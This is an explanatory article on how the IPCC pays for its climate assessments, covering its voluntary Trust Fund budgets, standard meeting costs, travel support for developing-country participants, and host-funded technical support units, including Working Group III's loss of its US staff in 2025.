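# How the IPCC produces global assessments on a small trust fund

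## What the IPCC does and who pays for each part

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of 195 governments that reports on what scientists know about climate change. Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), founded it in 1988. Its main products are assessments, which are long reviews of published research. According to *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a profile by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the IPCC does no new research and monitors no climate data, and participating scientists volunteer their time.

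Every assessment report comes with a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line before the IPCC releases it. Very few organisations that gather experts to review a literature also get nearly every government in the world to agree on the wording. A full set of reports takes five to seven years, a period called an assessment cycle. The IPCC completed the sixth set (AR6) in March 2023, and authors are now writing the seventh (AR7).

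The IPCC produces its assessments with a cash budget of about 10 million Swiss francs (CHF) a year. This small sum is enough for work that involves thousands of people only because it covers a fraction of that work.

### Who does what

The Panel consists of 195 governments, which meet in plenary session at least once a year. According to the IPCC, the Panel settles the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report, and elects the Bureau, a group of 34 that includes the Chair and guides the scientific work. Three working groups write the main reports. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The inventory task force (TFI) writes the methods countries use to count their own emissions. Each of these four bodies has two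 co-chairs, who sit on the Bureau.

Two kinds of staff support the IPCC's work, and the difference matters for funding. The Secretariat is a small permanent office in Geneva. Under a decision of the IPCC (2012), it manages the Trust Fund (the pool of cash contributions), organises the sessions of the Panel and the Bureau, and handles travel for participants entitled to support. The technical support units (TSUs) work for the co-chairs and help to prepare and produce the reports. Each working group has one, as does the task force, and the units are often split between two countries.

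The authors do not belong to any of these offices. According to Hicks and Ward, teams of lead authors write the reports under coordinating lead authors, and review editors supervise the work. Contributing authors supply smaller pieces. Each government also names an official as its focal point. Under the IPCC's role descriptions (2024), the focal point keeps a list of national experts and gathers the government's comments on drafts.

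The Panel decides by consensus, which roughly means that a text or budget passes without a vote once no government in the room maintains an objection. The IPCC's principles require delegates to use "all best endeavours" to reach consensus. If they can't, WMO's general regulations decide questions of procedure, while for reports the dissenting governments explain their views and can have them recorded. A single government therefore has no formal veto over a report, but it can take up a great deal of time in plenary, and each session costs the Trust Fund several hundred thousand francs. The outline of a planned report on methods for carbon dioxide removal, for example, was on the programme of the Panel's session in Hangzhou in February 2025 and again in Lima that October.

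### One report, from outline to approval

Working Group II's report for AR7, on impacts and adaptation, is a fair example of how the bills fall.

A report starts with an outline, little more than chapter titles and bullet points. Experts draft it at a scoping meeting, and the Panel then negotiates it. The AR7 outlines went to the Panel's session in Hangzhou, for which China provided the meeting facilities. According to the IPCC's budget paper (2025), the Trust Fund was to cover the other costs of running the session and 120 supported journeys, which are trips it pays for so that participants from developing countries and economies in transition (mainly formerly communist countries) can attend. Richer governments pay to send their own delegates.

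The next step is to choose authors. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the working group's part of the Bureau selects from the nominations, looking for scientific standing and a spread of disciplines and regions. This costs the Trust Fund very little, because government officials make nominations on their ordinary salaries and the support unit, which the Netherlands and Singapore host for Working Group II, does much of the sorting. But it commits a lot of money from universities and research institutes, which go on paying the salaries of scientists who spend part of their working week on the IPCC for several years.

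The authors then write the report, normally meeting in person four times at what the IPCC calls lead author meetings. The Trust Fund pays for supported authors' travel to these meetings, which came to about 130 journeys for the first Working Group II meeting. Governments or employers pay for the other authors' travel. A host country usually offers the venue, as Japan did in Osaka in March 2025 for the special report on cities, and Spain did in Bilbao the same month for authors working with the task force. Between meetings, the authors work from their own desks, and the support unit keeps the chapters consistent and on schedule.

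Drafts normally go out for review twice, first to experts and then to experts and governments together. The authors have to respond to the comments, and the review editors check that they do. The reviewers get no fee. A government's review typically involves several departments and ministries, as the IPCC notes in its description of the focal points. Civil servants do this work, and their time does not appear in the IPCC's accounts.

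The last step is approval. The delegates meet as the working group in plenary, with the co-chairs presiding and a panel of authors at hand. In the 2007 sessions for the fourth assessment, each sentence of the draft summary was shown on a giant screen. Delegates discussed it and often rewrote it completely, but the scientists had to agree that the new wording still matched the underlying chapters. Some sessions got through only a few paragraphs on the first day and finished late on the third night. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without going through them line by line. After the working group has approved the summary, the report goes to the Panel. The costs are divided much as they were for the Hangzhou session. A host provides the hall, the Trust Fund pays for supported journeys and running costs, and employers contribute another week of the authors' time. The Trust Fund then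 pays for publication and translation.

People who have sat through the line-by-line procedure disagree about whether it improves the summaries. Martin Parry, a former co-chair of Working Group II, thought that the plenary might alter some nuances but left the key conclusions intact. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author of the 2001 report, thought he saw attempts to blunt the message, though he too judged the result reasonably balanced. The procedure gives governments a stake in the text, and a good part of the cash goes toward it.

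### Three sources of support

The Trust Fund is the only one of the three that resembles a budget. It pays for meetings, travel for the participants it supports, publications, translation, and most of the Secretariat's staff. Meetings and the travel to them account for roughly half of its spending, and the Secretariat for a little over a quarter. The money comes mainly from governments, with smaller sums from WMO, UNEP and the secretariat of the UN climate convention.

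Host governments are the second source, and they mostly provide staff, premises or services instead of cash. According to the IPCC's list of these contributions for the first half of 2025, China and France hosted the support unit of Working Group I, the Netherlands and Singapore that of Working Group II, Malaysia, the United States and Germany that of Working Group III, and Japan and Pakistan that of the task force. Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States also host the Data Distribution Centre, which manages the data behind the reports. Some governments have given cash that the IPCC may spend only on the Malaysian unit, and this money does pass through the Trust Fund.

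Employers are the third source, and the hardest to see. In describing its funding, the IPCC acknowledges that governments support the participation of their countries' experts, but its list of in-kind contributions has no entry for authors' time. The list doesn't put a value on anything else either, although under the IPCC's financial procedures (1996) the Secretary was to quantify such gifts "to the extent feasible". So nobody can work out from the IPCC's accounts what an assessment costs. The accounts do show what the Trust Fund spent, which is much less. Calling the authors volunteers is also slightly misleading, because although the IPCC doesn't pay them, in most cases somebody else does.

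WMO and UNEP don't fit neatly into any of the three. WMO houses the Secretariat, administers the Trust Fund under its own financial rules and pays the salary of the Secretary of the IPCC, who heads the office. UNEP pays the Deputy Secretary. Both also contribute cash to the Trust Fund, but their combined payments make up only about a twentieth of what it has received since 1989. They mostly provide an existing legal and administrative structure, so the IPCC has never needed to set up its own payroll, audit or contracts. Even this support can shrink, as in the budget proposed for 2026, which charged the Trust Fund CHF 300,000 for administrative services that WMO had until then provided free.

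The Secretariat's hosting arrangement limits the Panel's control over it. When the Panel wanted to redefine the Secretariat's terms of reference in 2012, WMO and UNEP replied, in comments that the IPCC (2012) circulated, that neither the Panel nor its members had the authority to do so. The IPCC was a joint panel of the two organisations, not an independent treaty body, and the Secretariat answered to them. The technical support units, which governments had arranged for themselves, had no institutional link to WMO or UNEP.

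### How the arrangement arose

The IPCC was preceded by a much cheaper body, an advisory group on greenhouse gases that WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up in 1986. It had six members, two from each organisation. Skodvin's *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the IPCC's founding, reports that one observer likened them to private consultants to the heads of the three organisations. The US Department of Energy had rejected the findings of a 1985 expert conference because government officials hadn't prepared them. Other US agencies took climate change more seriously, and the agencies compromised by asking for an intergovernmental mechanism. Skodvin thinks a wish for more control over the process was one likely motive. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the IPCC's first Chair, wanted governments involved for a different reason. He told a sceptical colleague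 that many countries didn't trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

Both reasons made the new body larger, and Bolin's also made it more expensive, because scientists from poor countries could take part only if someone paid their fares. The founding text, WMO's *Res. 4 (EC-XL)* (1988), lists the body's tasks and requires it to report to WMO and UNEP, but sets no dues or budget. It was a resolution of WMO's Executive Council and not a treaty that obliged governments to pay, so the money had to come from voluntary contributions.

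Governments began making gifts at once, in much the same form as today. At the Bureau's first session, in February 1989, the head of WMO said that developing countries were staying away for lack of money, not lack of interest. The United States then explained that its $50,000 could go to the Secretariat's expenses and to invited experts, and added $10,000 for experts from developing countries in Working Group III, which it chaired (IPCC, 1989). Canada offered to support one participant from the Caribbean, and the Netherlands one from Indonesia. Saudi Arabia promised a sum to be named later. Working Group I, which had a British chair, gave the Meteorological Office in Bracknell as its contact address, an early case of a chair's country supplying the office. The support units developed informally in this way, without a founding decision.

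The IPCC's financial procedures of 1996 included a draft clause under which governments would contribute according to an indicative scale. The scale was based on the one the UN uses to divide its own costs, and no country would give less than 0.01 per cent of the total or more than 25 per cent. The Panel had to agree on the scale by consensus, so any government that expected to pay more under it could block it. The Panel adopted the rest of the procedures but deferred that clause and another that would have created a cash reserve. In its budget paper for October 2025, the IPCC still describes the contributions as voluntary.

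## Drawing up the trust fund's yearly budget

Because no government is obliged to pay into the Trust Fund, the Secretariat has to draw up each budget before it knows the year's income. It bases the budget on planned work, listing the meetings that the Panel, the Bureau and the authors expect to hold, pricing each one with a few standard costs, and adding its own staff and smaller items such as editing and software. Once the Panel approves the total, the Secretariat may spend up to that amount.

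### The standard costs

The IPCC's budget paper lists the four rates the Secretariat used for the budgets it presented in Lima in October 2025. The Secretariat budgets CHF 4,000 for each supported journey, wherever the traveller starts. For author and expert meetings, it adds 17 per cent of the travel cost as a contingency for meeting costs. It budgets CHF 70,000 a day on top of travel for a Panel session and CHF 30,000 a day for a Bureau session.

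For the second lead author meeting of Working Group II, planned for 2026, for example, the Secretariat allows for 130 supported journeys at CHF 4,000 each, or CHF 520,000. Adding 17 per cent (CHF 88,400) brings the budget line to CHF 608,400. This doesn't include authors whose travel is paid for by someone else, and there is no separate entry for renting a hall, which a host usually provides.

A four-day Panel session costs CHF 760,000, made up of CHF 480,000 for 120 journeys and CHF 280,000 for the four days. Sessions that approve a working group's report last five days, so they cost CHF 830,000. A two-day Bureau session with 31 supported journeys costs CHF 184,000.

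Any delegate can check the arithmetic in these lines on a phone, which helps when 195 governments have to agree on the total. But the total depends heavily on estimates of the number of journeys. The proposed budget for 2026 includes 1,367 journeys costing CHF 5.47 million, or 45 per cent of the total. The 2026 forecast presented to the Panel in Hangzhou in February 2025 included 152 journeys to a single science meeting of the inventory task force, when the correct number was 15. Correcting the error cut the budget by CHF 641,160, more than the cost of the whole Working Group II meeting.

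### The budget by category

The Secretariat sorts its spending into four categories. The amounts below are in millions of Swiss francs, and some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Category | 2025 (revised) | 2026 (proposed) | 2027 (forecast) | 2028 (indicative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing bodies | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Author and expert meetings | 2.86 | 4.84 | 5.12 | 1.31 |
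| Other expenditure | 2.56 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| Secretariat | 2.88 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Total | 10.41 | 12.06 | 12.46 | 9.81 |

Author and expert meetings take 40 per cent of the 2026 budget. The three working groups plan four lead author meetings between them, budgeted at CHF 2.01 million. The special report on cities has two more, at about CHF 515,000. The inventory task force, which writes reports on methods, has three, at CHF 1.11 million. Workshops, expert meetings and one small drafting meeting account for the remaining CHF 1.2 million.

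Two Panel sessions account for three quarters of the spending on governing bodies. The rest goes on two Bureau sessions, a meeting of the task force's own bureau, and travel to the UN climate negotiations and other UN meetings.

Established posts account for CHF 2.54 million of the Secretariat's CHF 3.18 million. The office had 17 staff and two junior professional officers in November 2024, according to the draft report of the Lima session (IPCC, 2026). Another CHF 600,000 goes to WMO for administrative support, computing and utilities. The IPCC depends on donations, but it budgets CHF 15,800 for fundraising, all of it for travel. That is about an eighth of one per cent of the total trust fund budget.

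The largest item under other expenditure is CHF 662,690 for scientific editing in five languages. At least some of that is a late bill for AR6. In Lima the Panel noted the delay and told the Secretariat to concentrate on the summaries and glossaries. Communications cost a little over CHF 500,000, the data management centres CHF 270,000, and support for the co-chairs CHF 200,000. Publishing and distributing reports costs CHF 200,000 in 2026 and CHF 600,000 in 2028, when the working groups' reports are due.

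The total budget changes less over a cycle than its parts do. The cost of author and expert meetings rises by almost four fifths between 2025 and 2027, then falls by about three quarters in 2028, after the last lead author meetings. In 2028 the Panel needs three five-day sessions to approve the three main reports, so spending on governing bodies rises by about CHF 800,000 from 2027. The cost of the Secretariat hardly changes. A body that used the same model but paused after one report would still need roughly CHF 3 million a year for its office during the pause, or would have to let the staff go and hire again.

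The last two columns are guesses about timing as well as cost. The Secretariat budgeted for the approval of all three reports in 2028, but governments have failed to agree on the schedule at four sessions in a row. Saudi Arabia and India want the reports finished in 2029. If they prevail, some of the cost will move to that year.

The 2025 budget barely changed in total, from the CHF 10.40 million the Panel had approved to a revised CHF 10.41 million, because two larger changes almost cancelled out. The Secretariat took out about CHF 909,000, mostly for meetings that it had postponed, dropped or made smaller. This cut the IPCC's planned meetings for the year by a fifth. The Secretariat then added about CHF 922,000 in earmarked contributions, which the IPCC can spend only on the purpose the donor has chosen. Nearly all of this was for the Malaysian support unit of Working Group III.

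### From indicative budget to audit

The Panel receives each year's budget several times. Under the IPCC's financial procedures, the Secretary prepares a proposed budget for the next year, a forecast for the year after that and an indicative budget for the third year, and sends them to governments at least 60 days before the session. The Panel also receives a revised budget for the current year. For example, the Panel received the 2026 budget as a forecast in Hangzhou and as a proposal in Lima, and can still revise it during 2026.

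The Panel approves the revised and proposed budgets but only "notes" the other two. Noting them ought to be a formality, but in Lima it took up much of a Thursday, according to Jessica Templeton, Brianna Botchwey and Deborah Davenport (2025) in *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, written for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental diplomacy. Saudi Arabia asked the Panel to delete the paragraphs noting the budgets for 2027 and 2028, arguing that they would prejudge the dispute over the schedule, and India also thought it premature to note them. The IPCC's legal officer advised that the financial procedures require the Panel to note the budgets, and that it doesn't need consensus to do so. Jim Skea, the Chair of the IPCC, pointed out that no final budget had ever matched the indicative one. The Panel still looked for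 a compromise wording. Ireland's delegate thought one draft of the caveat was "stating the obvious" but could live with it. In the evening the Panel settled on a footnote under which noting the budgets does not prejudge the approval of future activities.

A smaller group, the Financial Task Team, does most of the detailed work. The Panel is supposed to set one up for every assessment cycle to review income and spending and help prepare the budgets. Two government representatives chair it, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. Four more representatives form its core, and the Bureau selects all six from countries that have a seat on the Bureau. Other governments can also take part. At the four-day session in Lima, the co-chairs came from Kenya and Australia, and the team met five times before it brought a draft decision to the plenary.

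Preparation for Lima began earlier, when the Secretariat circulated its budget paper in August. Governments sent written questions, and a revised version came out five days before the session opened. The Panel has also asked the task team to hold informal virtual meetings between sessions. A government can question a budget line in writing, in the task team or in plenary, and it can delay the whole budget by refusing to agree in plenary.

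On the last day in Lima, the Panel approved the revised budget for 2025 and the proposed one for 2026. The IPCC's draft report lists them as CHF 10.4 million and CHF 12.1 million, respectively. The 2026 proposal included an additional CHF 300,000 that WMO wanted for administrative services, which would have tripled that charge from CHF 150,000 to CHF 450,000. Switzerland questioned the increase, and the Panel put off a decision on WMO's request until its 65th session, due in the second half of 2026. Without the additional CHF 300,000, the 2026 budget would be about CHF 11.76 million.

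After each year ends, an external auditor examines the accounts under WMO's financial rules and the international accounting standards for the public sector. The accounts include a comparison of the budget with actual spending. As in earlier years, the auditor gave the 2024 accounts a clean report, meaning they present the IPCC's finances fairly. The audit doesn't assess whether the budget was realistic, which governments have long asked.

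### Budgeted, spent and contributed

The Panel approved a budget of CHF 10.4 million for 2025. According to preliminary figures in an IPCC (2026) paper on fundraising, the Trust Fund spent CHF 6.9 million and received CHF 3.8 million in contributions. Contributions were CHF 6.6 million below the budget, but the Secretariat left more than half of that difference unspent. The actual deficit was CHF 3.1 million, which reduced the cash balance from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million.

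Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* gives an "annual operating budget of about $9 million from voluntary government contributions". That figure is well below the budget for either year, far above what governments contributed in 2025, and probably closest to what the Trust Fund spent. The Secretariat has also used "budget" loosely. In Lima, it warned the Panel that income was under CHF 4 million while "the budget" was over CHF 8 million, in the same week that the Panel approved budgets of more than CHF 10 million.

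Contributions have long tended to fall short of the budget, but for years this did little harm. The IPCC (2006) reported that contributions had averaged about CHF 5 million a year since 1998. In most years this was less than the approved budget, but it matched or exceeded what the Trust Fund spent. By 2025 contributions had fallen well below spending too. Inger Andersen, the head of UNEP, raised the problem when she addressed the Panel's March 2026 session, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

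The simplest reason for the underspending is that fewer people travel than the Secretariat budgets for. The Secretariat's progress report to the March session (IPCC, 2026) lists the number of people whose travel the Trust Fund paid for, which can be compared with the budgets.

| Meeting | Journeys in the budget | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| Task force lead author meeting, Istanbul, October 2025 | 80 | 54 |
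| Panel session, Lima, October 2025 | 120 | 78 |
| First lead author meeting of the three working groups, Paris, December 2025 | 325 | 251 |
| Cities report lead author meeting, Oslo, January 2026 | 55 | 46 |
| Two workshops, Reading, February 2026 | 50 | 36 |
| Bureau session, Geneva, February 2026 | 31 | 18 |
| All six | 661 | 483 |

The Trust Fund supported 73 per cent of the journeys budgeted for these meetings. The share of delegates in Lima was lower than it appears in the table, because the 78 people included Secretariat staff and translators.

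Meetings also tend to cost less than the standard rates imply. The Secretariat budgeted CHF 830,000 for the February session in Hangzhou and had recorded spending of CHF 625,209 by the end of June 2025. The third lead author meeting of Working Group I for AR6, held in person, cost the IPCC at most CHF 271,084, while the Secretariat budgets between CHF 420,000 and CHF 490,000 for the equivalent meetings in AR7. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the number of supported authors may have differed.

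The reasons for underspending have hardly changed in twenty years. The IPCC (2005) attributed an earlier underspend to generous support from India and other hosts, meetings held back to back with other events, careful travel planning, and people not turning up. In 2025 the Secretariat again arranged meetings back to back. It also left a post vacant and found outside money for its UN climate conference pavilion, which had been budgeted at CHF 100,000.

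Postponing a meeting only delays the expense, unless the IPCC eventually cancels the meeting. In October, the Secretariat moved three of the Chair's meetings from the 2025 budget to 2026. A second Bureau session stayed in the 2025 budget as a contingency but didn't take place until February 2026.

Virtual meetings save money. The fourth lead author meeting of Working Group I for AR6 took place online and cost the Trust Fund almost nothing, although the Secretariat cautioned that such meetings still need some funding. Hybrid meetings save very little if most people still travel. One Bureau session held in person cost a little over CHF 59,000, and a later hybrid one cost nearly CHF 56,000.

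Governments have complained about the padding for years. At its 35th session, during the fifth assessment cycle, the IPCC asked the working groups for estimates that were "close to reality" and told the Secretariat to narrow the gap between planned and actual spending. In Lima, Japan urged the Secretariat to use actual spending to estimate future budgets. By 21 October, the Trust Fund had spent CHF 4.6 million of its 2025 budget, yet the Panel was about to approve a revised total of CHF 10.4 million for the year. The Paris meeting was still to come, but it could account for only a fraction of the difference.

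The Panel nevertheless decided to keep the standard costs, "bearing in mind that expenditures may be lower than the budget". I think this would be defensible, though awkward, if the budget were only a spending limit, because the money to fly in a delegate from every eligible country would already be approved. A budget based on past attendance would assume that some poor countries will stay away. But the Panel also has to use the budget to persuade donors, and a finance ministry that sees a third of it go unspent has an easy excuse to give less.

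For fundraising, the Secretariat now makes a separate, lower estimate by subtracting the savings it has seen in the past from the budgets. The estimates are CHF 8.8 million for 2026, CHF 9.8 million for 2027 and CHF 7.6 million for 2028, which are between a fifth and just over a quarter below the budgets for those years. Part of the difference comes from other assumptions, such as an end to the Trust Fund's payments for the data centres. These estimates and the accounts are better guides than the approved budgets to what an assessment takes out of the Trust Fund.

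### Whose travel the Trust Fund pays for

The IPCC saves the most money through its rule that the Trust Fund supports travel only for participants from developing countries and economies in transition. At its 35th session, the Panel described this support as a purpose of the Trust Fund and urged developed countries in particular to keep paying for their own experts.

The working groups have appointed 664 authors for AR7, and the Secretariat budgeted 325 journeys for their first meeting in Paris. At the standard rate, travel for the other 340 or so authors would have cost nearly CHF 1.4 million for that meeting and would cost more than CHF 5 million over the usual four. That total is well above what the Trust Fund received from all its contributors in 2025.

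The rule relies on the authors' governments and employers to pay instead. If a rich country's government stops funding travel, its authors cannot claim from the Trust Fund, however good they are, and the Panel can only urge the government to reconsider. The rule covers eligible authors' travel, but not their weeks of work between meetings.

Support for governments is also limited. The Trust Fund pays for one delegate from each eligible country to attend Panel sessions, up to 120 in all. A single delegate can't attend meetings held at the same time. In Lima, one group negotiated the AR7 schedule while another worked on the outline of the carbon removal report and the Financial Task Team held its own meetings. Sessions also run late. Several delegations complained in Lima that the Panel had made critical decisions after the scheduled close, when few countries were still in the room, and that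 this hurt developing countries and small island states most.

The obvious remedy is to pay for a second delegate. The IPCC Secretariat calculated the cost for 2026 to 2029 in *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025), a paper for the Lima session. Another 120 journeys per session would cost CHF 480,000. The total would be CHF 2.88 million for the six sessions at which the Panel expects to approve reports, or CHF 4.32 million for all nine sessions in the period. The Secretariat would also need more staff time and larger rooms.

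Supporters argued that a country with one delegate cannot take part properly when groups meet in parallel. Others pointed to the Trust Fund's deficits and suggested running the meetings better or using hybrid formats more. Many developing countries distrust hybrid formats because of poor connections, unreliable power and awkward time zones. Skea found general support for the cheaper option but no consensus on the more expensive one. The Panel postponed the decision to its 65th session at the latest.

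The cheaper option averages CHF 720,000 a year, nearly a fifth of the contributions for 2025. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the Secretariat assumed that all 120 countries would use the second ticket. If no more people travelled on second tickets than the Trust Fund supported in Lima, six sessions would cost less than CHF 1.9 million.

Low attendance also raises doubts about how much the proposal would achieve. Only 90 of the 195 member countries sent delegates to Lima, and many of the first tickets went unused. Some delegations, particularly from the least developed countries, reported persistent trouble with visas and logistics. With a second ticket, countries that already attend could follow more of the negotiations, but it would do little for a country whose first delegate couldn't get a visa.

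## Staffing the technical support units with host-government money

Apart from the earmarked money for Malaysia, the Trust Fund pays for almost none of the people who organise the writing of the reports. They work in the technical support units, whose host governments provide most of the salaries, offices and equipment.

### What a unit does

A technical support unit writes to authors and reviewers, organises their meetings, compiles and edits the drafts, and coordinates the review. *International Climate Change Assessments* (2011) gives this description. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress. Members of Congress had asked GAO what the United States was paying the IPCC for.

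Much of the technical support units' work comes before anyone writes a chapter. Working Group III's unit spent much of 2024 on the scoping meeting for AR7, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2024). Its staff in Malaysia looked at 23 venues in Kuala Lumpur, seriously considered 12 and asked three for bids, after checking room sizes, dates and prices against a list of requirements. The heads of the units also drew up a timetable for the whole cycle, fitting seven reports around holidays and review periods.

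The scoping meeting attracted 2,210 nominations, 1,007 of them for Working Group III. According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025), the co-chairs and other Bureau members chose 240 people to invite, and the units sent them the practical details. Working Group III held three webinars in one day for experts who weren't invited, timed for different parts of the world, and 643 people registered. Seven staff from the unit's American offices worked at the scoping meeting in December.

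Once the authors are in place, a technical support unit's work shifts to helping them. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) describe some of the support for Working Group III, which now has 222 authors and review editors. The working group produced a handbook for them, the unit collected a first rough draft of every chapter in time for an internal review in February 2026, and support staff look after the authors' online portal. Until February 2025, the unit could also call on American specialists for editing, graphics and data.

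References also take work, especially those that have not been peer reviewed. According to GAO, authors must explain where such a source comes from, and the co-chairs and the Secretariat collect and index these sources so that reviewers can ask to see them. The co-chairs presumably leave much of their share of the collecting and indexing to the technical support unit.

About ten people did this work for Working Group III at the start of 2025, roughly one for every 22 authors and review editors who joined later that year. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin explains that the task force's unit has a more permanent job because the task force keeps refining its methods and their software.

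### How the choice of co-chairs decides who pays

Each working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chair from the developed country is "supposed to bring support for a TSU with them", Skea told the climate news site Carbon Brief (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). When governments elect that co-chair, they are therefore also largely deciding which country will pay for the staff. A candidate whose government refuses to pay is presumably hard to elect, however good the candidate's research.

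The table compares the hosts GAO listed for the fifth assessment with those in the IPCC's list of in-kind contributions for the first half of 2025. Japan's entry in the earlier column comes from the IPCC's accounts.

| Body | Fifth assessment | AR7 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group I | Switzerland | China, France |
| Working Group II | United States | Netherlands, Singapore |
| Working Group III | Germany | Malaysia, United States, Germany |
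| Inventory task force | Japan | Japan, Pakistan |

Developing countries have become more prominent among the hosts. According to the IPCC's budget paper of March 2018, seven governments, including India, Peru and South Africa, supported the four units in the sixth assessment.

Japan has paid for the task force's unit throughout, but the other units change host countries. The United States hosted Working Group II's unit for the fifth assessment and Working Group III's for the seventh. A new host generally has to hire new staff, which takes time. The last of Working Group III's five staff in Washington started work eighteen months after the IPCC completed the sixth assessment.

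### What the hosts pay

Few governments publish what a technical support unit costs them. The United States and Japan are the exceptions, because the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the American figures and Japan's money passes through the IPCC's accounts.

| Unit | Who paid | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit hosted by the United States | 13 federal agencies | 2003–2010 | $1.5 million a year on average, in 2010 dollars |
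| Inventory task force | Japan | 2014–2024 | CHF 1.2 million a year on average |
| Working Group III, Malaysian part | Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, United States | Contributions for 2023–2025 | CHF 904,508 in total |

The United States spent $12.1 million on the unit over the eight years. Annual spending fell to $0.5 million in 2008, after the IPCC published its fourth assessment, and rose to $2.1 million in 2010 as work on the fifth got under way. In 2009 and 2010 the United States spent more on the unit than it contributed to the Trust Fund.

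Thirteen agencies pooled money at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which passed it to the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of universities in Colorado. UCAR then ran the budget of a unit at the Carnegie Institution for Science, on the Stanford campus in California. GAO could not find the figures in any budget document or on the agencies' websites. The State Department had given Congress a total for the Trust Fund that included about $3.5 million for an unrelated observation programme, and the figures for the unit listed one year's funding under the wrong year. Since the American government could not reliably report its own spending, it is unlikely that anyone has a good total for all the hosts.

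Japan paid CHF 990,930 for the task force's unit in 2024, down from a recent peak of CHF 1.38 million in 2019. In total, it has paid about CHF 41 million for the unit, nearly seven times its ordinary contributions. The IPCC has left these payments out of its main table of contributors since 2014 because it treats them as pass-through funds. Japan ranks ninth among donors by ordinary contributions, but would rank second, behind the United States, if its payments for the unit were counted.

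The Malaysian figure is a budget line that combines several years of gifts, not a year's running cost. The office was so small in 2025 that it probably spent much less.

At CHF 1 million to 2 million each, the four units would cost their hosts between CHF 4 million and CHF 8 million a year. This is a rough estimate based on figures from two hosts in different periods, and the units that two governments share may cost more. Even the low end is slightly more than the CHF 3.8 million that all donors gave the Trust Fund in 2025. Without the hosts, the IPCC would need to raise at least twice as much cash.

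### How Working Group III lost its American staff

In January 2025 most of Working Group III's unit was in the United States. Five people, including the head of the unit and the head of science, worked in Washington at the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates federal climate research. Technical specialists in Asheville, North Carolina, who had long worked on US government climate assessments, were on call. At Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia in Kuala Lumpur, the unit had one administrator and some temporary help, and was about to advertise for a senior scientist. The working group's co-chairs were Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, and Joy Jacqueline Pereira, who is based in Malaysia.

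On 14 February the American staff had to stop all work for the IPCC. Six days later Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NASA had terminated the unit's contract and that the State Department's delegation could not travel to the Panel's session in Hangzhou. The administration also barred Calvin from going, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Trump Could Be Derailing A Major Global Climate Report*. A NASA spokesperson attributed the termination to guidance on cutting "non-essential consulting contracts". NASA managed contracts for the research programme that housed the staff, and the agency's leadership, rather than the programme, ended this one, according to Keating and colleagues, who draw on reporting in the journal Science.

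The staff kept their jobs at first but could no longer help the working group. Merner (2025) reported in *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting* that nine of the unit's ten people were American personnel. Merner, who works for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and was on her way to Hangzhou as an observer, added that the stoppage also sidelined a federal team that provided editing, graphics and computing.

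The session went ahead, the first in the IPCC's history without the United States, but Skea told Carbon Brief that around 60 member countries miss every session and that nobody in the meeting mentioned the American absence. The Panel agreed on the outline of Working Group III's report, along with the other two. It helped that the unit had already done most of the preparation, including the December scoping meeting and the documents that followed in January. If NASA had ended the contract three months earlier, the working group would have lost seven of the people running the scoping meeting.

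Skea said there was no comparable case in the IPCC's history, and that the United States had not formally told the IPCC anything. He thought "creative solutions" would be possible. Frank Jotzo, an Australian economist and former lead author for the working group, expected other developed countries to step in with money and posts.

Support for the unit took a while to arrive. Australia paid CHF 96,219 for the Malaysian office in June 2025. In August, Westphal, the unit's head of science, announced that he was continuing in the same job at the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Germany. RIFS's page *Dr. Michael Ian Westphal* describes him as directing the science for the whole of AR7. A senior scientist joined the Kuala Lumpur office in October. Staff at Singapore Management University, which also hosts part of Working Group II's unit, took on the authors' portal. In March 2026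 the working group was hiring two more people for Luxembourg. In its progress report from that month, the group thanks nine governments for their support and no longer mentions an office in Washington or Asheville.

Germany's part is important but hard to measure. In the IPCC's list of in-kind contributions for the first half of 2025, German support for Working Group III's unit is described only as "Hosting" and, unlike the entries for the other units, isn't marked as belonging to AR7. Westphal announced his move after that period had ended. When the working group thanked Germany in 2026, it did mention AR7. Germany also supported the same working group's unit for the fifth assessment, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has a page on such a unit, *Technical Support Unit (TSU) für den Co-Vorsitzenden der Arbeitsgruppe III des Weltklimarates*.

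The IPCC still listed the United States as a host for the first half of 2025, and the March 2026 report thanks it along with the other eight governments. The IPCC's *Working Group III Mitigation of Climate Change*, the group's web page, still named Calvin as co-chair in June 2026, months after the United States had announced that it would leave the IPCC.

The CHF 904,508 that the Panel budgeted for the Malaysian office in October 2025 included contributions the United States had made for 2023 and 2024. Because that money was in the Trust Fund, the office could still use it eight months after NASA ended the contract for the staff in the United States.

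Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* reported a prediction that losing the unit would ensure delays in the working group. There is little sign of delays so far. Working Group III's authors first met in December 2025, in the same week as the other two groups, and delivered their first rough drafts on time. Their second meeting was planned for Riyadh in May 2026 but moved online because of travel restrictions in the Middle East, the IPCC (2026) told a UN climate meeting in June.

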